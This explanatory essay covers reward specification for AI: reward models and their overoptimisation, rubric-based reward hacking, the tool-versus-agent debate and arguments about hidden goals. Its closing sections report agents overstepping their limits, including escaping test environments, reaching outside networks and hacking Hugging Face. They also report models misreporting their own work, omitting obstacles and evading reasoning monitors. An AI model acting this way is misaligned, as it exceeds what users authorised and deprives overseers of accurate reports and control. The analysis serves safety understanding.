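A robot that literally follows the written reward crosses the lava. So does a robot that averages over the three possibilities, since the straight route averages 14. Accounting for uncertainty doesn't change the route here unless the robot is also cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. Its worst case is 8, compared with −6 for the straight route.

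The worst-case rule needs a sensible zero point. If the robot measured every route against the straight one, the straight route would score 0 in all three cases, while the detour would score −6, +14 and −26. The robot would then go straight through the lava, because the detour has the lower worst score. In a comparison of several zero points, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best.

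Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, but the robot still coped by heading for a target on which both sensors agreed.

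In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and no indicator for lava. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. The method still worked nearly as well, because rewards that penalised lava-like numbers explained the designer's choice equally well. In another version, a classifier first labelled each square as one of the three familiar terrains, and every robot did worse. A robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The new method did worse because it used weighted sums of the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned from the labels, and the labels are not a weighted sum of those numbers.

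This directly addresses the problem of moving from a small world to a larger one, but it makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, a giant pot of gold. They expect robots will need to ask the designer about new cases. The true reward must also be among the candidates, or close to one of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates can include rewards the designer can't write, as long as the robot can assign them probabilities. But if every candidate is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in the terrain's colour, probably none will match what Alice wants.

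### Learning from comparisons

People who can't write a reward or demonstrate a task can often say which of two results they prefer. Most work on language models uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 to turn such choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a score 2 points higher for A predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

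A reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a single number, or score, for each answer. To train it, developers show it pairs of answers that people have compared. For each pair, the model gives a probability that people preferred each answer, and the penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to the one they chose. If it gave answer A a probability of 88 per cent and people chose A, the penalty is about 0.13. If they chose B, it is about 2.1. The training program adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, and afterwards the model can score answers that nobody has compared.

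Developers then train a second model to produce answers that score highly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that asking people directly would cost too much, because this training needs massive numbers of judgements. It also describes an early success from 2022, when human raters preferred a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to a model with 175 billion parameters and no comparable training.

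### How far to trust a learned score

A reward model is a proxy, and optimising it too hard can lower true quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers a question with a good answer (quality 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49 per cent of the time, and a trick answer (0.4) 2 per cent of the time. The reward model correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one but ranks the trick answer first.

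Suppose the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers generated | Average quality of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

With four answers, at least one is probably good and a trick is unlikely, but with a hundred there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one is a trick. Someone who checked the reward model on ordinary answers would find it nearly always right. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) therefore argues that a reward model's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its overall accuracy.

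Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in GPT-3-style models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons using its "gold" scores and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. As they optimised the smaller models' scores, the gold score first rose and then fell.

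When they kept the best of n answers, the gold score closely followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, and so measures how far the answers have moved from what the model would normally produce. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, R peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. At 60,000 answers it is down to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

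Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalising the trained model for moving away from the original had about the same effect as stopping training early.

The simplest kind of random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the learned score is then a gain in the true score, so the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise follows some other distribution or something else causes the fall. One possibility is that the errors favour certain bad answers, as in the example with the trick. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a reward model does no harm if its scores are all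 too high by the same amount, and that under other conditions true quality can fall from the start, or fall and then improve.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to find out how much adding data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could achieve.

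Their theory predicts that the gain grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. When M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) grows by only 40 per cent. The formula explained 99 per cent of the variation among their smallest reward models, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a model in place of people. They selected among ready-made answers and did not train a new model on the scores.

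Collecting new comparisons as the model changes also helps, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before.

### Automatic checks and written rubrics

Developers of language models can write the reward for some tasks instead of learning it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if a program can compare the result with a definitive right answer, as in much of mathematics and code. For other tasks, the reward has to come from people or from models that imitate human judgement.

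*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes a typical combination of fixed rules and judging models. The rules check logic, code and whether the model followed instructions, while another model checks answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without a right answer, a model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. For research reports, a model uses a list of criteria, called a rubric, and judges each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

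Even in mathematics, checking answers automatically can go wrong. Step 3.5 Flash reports that, over 450 steps of training, results were 2.0 per cent better on average with a model as the checker than with a standard program that compares final answers. One likely reason is that such programs can reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. Software tests can be much worse, as OpenAI found when it audited two sets of coding problems.

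Rubrics add two more sources of error, since the judge may misapply the criteria and the criteria may omit something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One model marked the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models marked them again afterwards.

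With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the criteria newly credited at each checkpoint early in training, and 65 per cent by the end. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 per cent. Often a criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit when the response did only one. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

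The better judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained medical model with the original, first with the rubrics and then without them. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions with the rubrics, but the original on 78.4 per cent without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

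A plausible reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The researchers ran each training configuration once and used models as judges, so the exact figures could change, but the pattern appeared in all four of their main runs.

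How the criteria are added up also affects what a model learns. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five minor items. An answer with all the minor items and no ambulance scores 10 out of 15, while one with the ambulance and two minor items scores 9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that models trained on weighted sums learn to give up important items for several minor ones. Their answers covered more items but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to criteria from physicians that weren't used in training. The answers became more appropriate when the rubric's criteria were grouped, with their wording unchanged, into sets that an answer had to satisfy together. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests hiding some of the criteria during training.

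Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic about judges. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various judges to grade the answers against rubrics, and had three leading models score the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive judge, achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement on average, at about 1 per cent of the leading models' grading cost. The judges whose grades agreed most with those of the leading models didn't always produce the best trained models, although very weak judges did harm.

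This conflicts with Mahmoud and colleagues less than it appears to. Plesner and colleagues scored the trained models with rubrics, so an answer could have become longer and less accurate in ways the rubrics ignored without losing points. Their results are good evidence that developers can save money on applying a rubric, but little evidence about whether the rubric measures the right thing.

The evidence suggests that rewards get worse as tasks become harder to check, though neither team trained a model on automatically checked tasks for comparison. Rewards can also fail on checkable tasks if they measure something other than correctness. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with known answers, using a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the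 end, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a separate set of 320 questions, 141 answers that had been right before training were wrong afterwards, and only 4 had improved.

### Cases unlike the examples

The coffee designer can ask tasters to try two cups at a time and say which they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score a cup from its temperature, colour and volume. Nobody has to define good coffee or decide in advance how to weigh heat against volume.

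The tasters' choices give no direct information about drinks they never tried. In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, the quality of each answer is independent of all the others, so the data don't change the expected quality of an answer that appears in no comparison. A real reward model can do better because similar things are often similarly good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that a learned reward remains a useful basis when the new problem differs mildly, for example by having some additional states. That would be reasonable for a slightly larger cup, but lava was also an additional state for Alice's robot.

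The agent may give no sign that it has reached such a case. A commenter on the essay *agi will have learnt utility functions* points out that an agent whose utility function has broken down can pursue a bizarre goal consistently, without behaving erratically. The robot in the lava example had a warning because its candidate rewards scored the straight route differently. A single reward model provides no such warning, since it gives one number for every input, whether or not the input is familiar.

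Developers can get a similar warning by training several reward models and checking whether they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which combining several models reduced the damage from over-optimisation. But the models learn from the same comparisons and may make the same mistake. If every cup in the tasting contained coffee, for example, they could all give hot brown soup a high score, and developers would see no disagreement to warn them.

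## Does pursuing a real-world goal need a separate breakthrough?

People now ask AI agents for things as vague as "I have coffee" and often get them. A LessWrong post from May 2012 gave little reason to expect this. It argued that a "utility" over the real world would seem to require a major breakthrough in the philosophy of mind. In the comments, its author added that predictors could become far better than people without showing any trace of a desire to change the world, and that such a desire would be incredibly difficult to build even on purpose.

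This argument combines three claims:

- An optimiser of formal functions and an agent with a chosen goal about the real world are different artefacts.
- Building the agent takes an advance that work on optimisers will not supply.
- A powerful maximiser of real-world goals will therefore not arise by accident.

Any of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. An engine and a car are different things, but an engine maker doesn't need a breakthrough to build a car. An advance can also be necessary and still happen by accident, as Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin did.

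### Tools and agents

The LessWrong post tried to explain a distinction from Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the part that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, Karnofsky says tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then reports the action to its user, along with the likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software, so they could run even a very general AI as a tool. People could then inspect its reasoning and safely test a utility function before giving it to an agent.

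Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by what happens to the system's answer, while the LessWrong post's distinction depends on what the function measures. A chess program that submits its own moves is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, although its goal concerns only the board. A program that advises doctors on how to make a patient well is a tool, but someone still has to define "well" for it. Someone therefore has to specify what a system should look for even if it has no power to act.

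Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, made much the same point in his reply. Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a short program that builds a utility function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky identified four tasks that the sketch didn't explain how to do: working out what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good plans without examining every possible plan, and explaining the result to the user. An agent must do all of these except the last.

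The tool's explanation also causes a problem. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a search through billions of lines of play, which nobody could read. If the designer then scores the tool on the accuracy of its reports, the tool has a goal that involves its users. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies. This outcome makes the report accurate and meets the patient's request, because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

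*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* drew similar objections from its readers. One imagined a user asking a tool for "peace on earth". The tool displays an instruction to press Enter, and two years later only the crickets are left. Another pointed out that a tool has to predict the effects of displaying a plan, which may differ from the effects of carrying it out, because people may follow only half of it or react in some other way.

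A commenter on the LessWrong post about optimisers answered it more directly. They agreed that a general AI would need a far more complex utility function than a driving robot would, but took the vagueness of "utility" in these discussions as a sign of difficult work still to do. This is a fair answer, because the post suggests that a formal definition may not exist but doesn't show that one is impossible. But the commenter didn't say how much work remained, or whether better optimisers would do any of it.

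A modest version of the claim that the two artefacts differ still holds. A program that searches for proofs in Lean has no real-world goal, such as making coffee, and a faster search won't give it one. But the same optimiser could search for ways to make coffee if someone supplied a world-model and a way to score the results. The post's own example of a self-driving car lies between the two. The proof-search program lacks the world-model and the scoring method, and the dispute is about how hard those are to make.

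### Why developers build agents

Karnofsky thought that we should picture general AI as a tool by default. Yudkowsky doubted that even ordinary software fits this picture, since computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without human approval. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools because agents are faster and more intelligent.

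Suppose a trade takes one second of computing and one second for a person to approve it. Faster software can at most double the firm's speed as long as a person must approve each trade. A person's contribution can also become harmful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong thing.

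On this argument, agents should be more intelligent than tools because a system learns better when it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. For instance, a medical trial that stops once the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. An agent can also imitate any tool by doing nothing but report, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

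One critic replied that most of the intelligence in such systems will come from training very large models to predict fixed data, which involves no agency. Current agents fit both views, since developers usually start with such a model and then train it to act.

The line between advice and action is also less firm than Karnofsky's two steps suggest. Google Maps only makes suggestions, but so many drivers follow them that the suggestions can change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best way to use everything they own, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI may be the most effective thing they own. Following that plan would turn the tool into an agent.

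These arguments give strong reasons to expect developers to build agents, but they don't make an agent's goals easier to specify. They make the problem more pressing, because developers have reasons to build agents even if they can't choose the agents' goals exactly.

### Five ways to specify a cup of coffee

*Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* examines what a designer would have to do to give a superintelligence even a simple utility function, such as one that is 1 if you have coffee and 0 if you don't. The post acknowledges that this would be a terrible goal. It considers five approaches and concludes that none of them leads to a formal goal chosen in advance.

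The author can't see how anyone would begin to define "having coffee" by the positions and properties of atoms, and compares the task to defining a cat by properties of pixels. That assessment still holds. Such a definition could also fail whenever the agent's ontology changed, just as the diamond maximiser's definition could.

But the cat comparison suggests a way around the problem. Programs can recognise cats in pictures, and once training ends, such a program is an ordinary mathematical function from pixels to a number. Nobody wrote the function by hand, but a designer can freeze all its parameters before an agent starts work.

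The post imagines an AI that tries things while a person tells it, each time, whether they have coffee. The author sets this approach aside because nobody has specified the goal in advance. That objection is fair for an agent that learns as it acts, but developers can instead collect people's judgements first, train a reward model on them and freeze it. They then have an explicit function before the agent acts, though no proof that it means "I have coffee". The author hoped a formal goal would allow such proofs.

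If the AI already understands language, a designer might also just ask it for coffee. The author objects that this assumes the AI can turn the request into a formal function and is motivated to maximise it. The designer would first have to give the AI the goal of interpreting requests and carrying them out, which looks far harder to formalise than the coffee goal.

This verdict has aged the worst of the five. Developers trained models to predict text and then to follow instructions, without having to formalise "do what people ask", and the models now interpret "bring me coffee" much as a person would. The author's doubt about motivation still stands, since a model that can explain a request well may not act on it in every situation.

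The fourth route is to give a formal version of the request to an AI that can reason about formal systems. The author considers this even worse, because someone must already have formalised "I have coffee". Today a designer could easily get a draft from a language model, which might write a program that checks the weight and temperature of a cup and its distance from the drinker. But the author is still right that formalising the request is difficult, because somebody would have to work out what the program omits, much as mathematicians have to check that a Lean statement matches the conjecture they had in mind.

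Finally, one might object that such an agent is possible because a person could decide to slavishly maximise a simple function. The author replies that the person would have to either formalise "having coffee", which is the original problem, or rely on intuition, in which case they wouldn't be maximising a formal function. This reasoning is sound, but the example also shows that people can fetch coffee in kitchens they have never seen without formally defining the goal. Agents that write software from a short request also manage without a formal definition, so a designer can build a competent agent without answering the formal question.

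One commenter on the post suggests specifying the goal indirectly. The designer would describe a process for working out what people want, such as long, careful deliberation, and define the goal as the result. The commenter admits that the best-known proposal of this kind doesn't work. This approach would also require a formal description of the people deliberating, which is harder to write than one of coffee.

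The author concludes that if nobody can supply a formal goal about the real world, then formal results about utility functions don't matter in the real world, including proofs that simple ways of adding an off switch fail. This conclusion is too broad, because a theorem about maximisers applies to any function that a system maximises, as long as the theorem's other assumptions hold, and a frozen reward model is such a function. The theorems are less informative about a system that doesn't reliably maximise anything.

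### Understanding a goal and having it

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models should make people at MIRI more optimistic. To illustrate their earlier view, he cited, among other examples, a 2017 talk by Nate Soares. The talk used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares's first explanation was that the broom's objective function omits other things Mickey cares about.

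Soares also pointed out that the broom maximises an expected score. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and the broom is 99 per cent sure that it is full. If another bucket would make the broom 99.9 per cent sure, fetching it raises the expected score from 0.99 to 0.999, so the broom fetches it. Soares thought the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at such a task.

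Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing three achievements. An AI understands human values if it can predict people's judgements. People have specified those values if they have a function they can consult that openly gives the value of any outcome. The AI cares about the values if they guide what it does. Understanding alone isn't enough for a specification, because the AI might lie or give no answer. But GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers when people asked it whether something was right or wrong. Barnett expected that people could soon ask a successor about any outcome and use its answers as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

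People at MIRI answered that they had always thought the hard part was getting an AI to care about a goal. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes one of them, who had long held that most of the problem lies in pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all". Barnett has good evidence that they once expected specifying the goal to be hard too. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Another member of the group conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would be so good at language so early.

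The remaining problem may still be hard. A defender of MIRI's position argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong goals. If an AI is mistaken about chemistry, it will make bad predictions, and training will correct it. But suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, and training produces one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it realizes that making diamonds now will let it calculate more digits later, it will make diamonds throughout training, so its results will look the same as those of an AI with the intended goal.

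A critic replied that developers control the training signal, so it can penalise bad behaviour just as it penalises false beliefs. That works for any goal that leads to bad behaviour during training, but the signal can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour during training. The example of pi shows that a hidden goal is possible, but not how often training would produce one.

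Using a language model as the value function would also bring back the problems of learned scores. The model judges a description of an outcome, so it may approve a harmful plan if the description leaves out the harm. Like a reward model, it may also choose well among a few ordinary plans but badly when a search covers millions. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, and says MIRI didn't demand it in its earlier essays. He may be right about the essays, but a stronger search will still find more of the model's mistakes.

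According to *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*, a designer who has a good utility function still needs a way to make an agent pursue it. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but the trained agent may end up pursuing something else that happened to go along with reward. For example, developers might add a reward for discovering interesting patterns so that an agent keeps exploring when other rewards are rare. The post warns that this could leave the agent with an almost unlimited drive for knowledge and computing power.

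Commenters on the post disagree about how hard this is to fix. One thinks designers could find or build variables in the agent's world-model for a few ordinary things, such as sand, and then write the utility function in terms of them. Each variable might need specialised work, and the commenter accepts that sand seems easier than goodness. Another isn't optimistic that researchers will make world-models readable enough in time.

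The claim that real-world goals need a separate advance therefore looks about half right. A model can't predict text well without learning how people use words like "coffee", so ordinary progress in machine learning supplied most of the interpretation that seemed mysterious in 2012, without a breakthrough in the philosophy of mind. Training on people's judgements then made models act on these interpretations most of the time. Neither kind of training provides a way to choose a goal and be confident that the agent has it.

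### Agents that exceed their instructions

Developers made AI systems into agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, notes that building agents makes business sense because users want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped a test environment to fix some broken tests.

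In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a new agent, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it acted beyond its instructions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reports that the decision followed internal tests and that the company confirmed it on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done.

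Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model would push ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, but better at completing difficult tasks without help.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up on difficult tasks. Suppose an agent needs a file that it has no permission to open. If training rewards only finished tasks, the agent gains by finding another way to get the file. If training penalises every detour, the agent may also give up when a link is broken and the user would gladly have let it look elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, the agent has to consider who owns the file, what the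 user is allowed to see and what they would say if it asked, so "within scope" is about as hard to specify as "I have coffee".

OpenAI's decision doesn't mean that the model usually ignored its instructions, and Jain called the company's bar for releases extremely high. Still, the problem seems different from the broom's. Misunderstanding could explain why an agent sometimes went too far, but it is a weaker explanation for false reports about its own work. Those may have other innocent causes, such as the model losing track of what it has done.

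OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their system card, the accompanying safety report, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests they did about as well as OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning.

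Zvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on proxies. But some of OpenAI's own evidence counts against Zvi's view. In a recent study, it looked at models that often "metagame", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

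OpenAI ran that study on its own models, but outside researchers may soon be able to check such results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised four organisations "deep access" to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

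The results for GPT-6.2 count against the idea that agents automatically become more reliable as they become more capable, but they don't show that reliability requires a breakthrough. OpenAI had only weeks between shelving one model and releasing the next, so the lack of improvement is compatible with slow progress.

### Whether a maximiser could arise by accident

The 2012 post argues that desires about the real world are extremely hard to program, so a powerful AI wouldn't have them merely because people describe it in words that suggest desires. This is convincing for hand-written software, but training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and nobody has to describe that behaviour first. Natural selection works in a similar way, and it produced people with many goals about the real world without a specification for any of them.

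Agents now do things in the real world that nobody asked for. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, an internal OpenAI model, separate from GPT-6.1 Astra, found a gap in its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, agents with a cybersecurity test to complete hacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack.

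In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. That count is the plaintiff's, but even the few incidents that OpenAI has confirmed are enough to show that an agent can have unwanted effects in the real world that nobody gave it the goal of causing.

The incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence about maximisers. The Hugging Face agents appear to have been working on a task people had set, by means nobody had authorised. A maximiser like the diamond maximiser would keep the same goal from one task to the next and would always gain from more of what it values. An agent that stops when it has finished its task doesn't behave like this. *We cannot directly choose an AGI’s utility function* predicts that general AI systems will begin with conflicting goals and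 settle into a consistent utility function only after modifying themselves several times. That is speculation, and the incidents neither confirm it nor rule it out.

A maximiser with a purely formal goal could also affect the real world. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* accepts that people can specify goals such as playing Go as well as possible or proving Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its author finds it conceivable that a superintelligence with one of these goals would turn all available matter into a computer, but hadn't yet thought through the objections. To do this, the system would need a world-model that includes computers and ways to get more of them. It could then treat more computing power as a means to a proof, even though its goal mentions only numbers.

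A commenter answered that AlphaGo plays Go without any conception of its own actions, and that a superintelligence aimed at such a problem would most likely work the same way, since such systems are easier to build. This is reassuring about AlphaGo, whose model contains only the board, but less so about mathematics, because the language models that now write proofs have also learned about computers and networks from their training text. Developers can make such a model's world small again by running it on a machine with no outside connection, but they have to be sure that the barrier has no gap like the one the agent found on 20 September.
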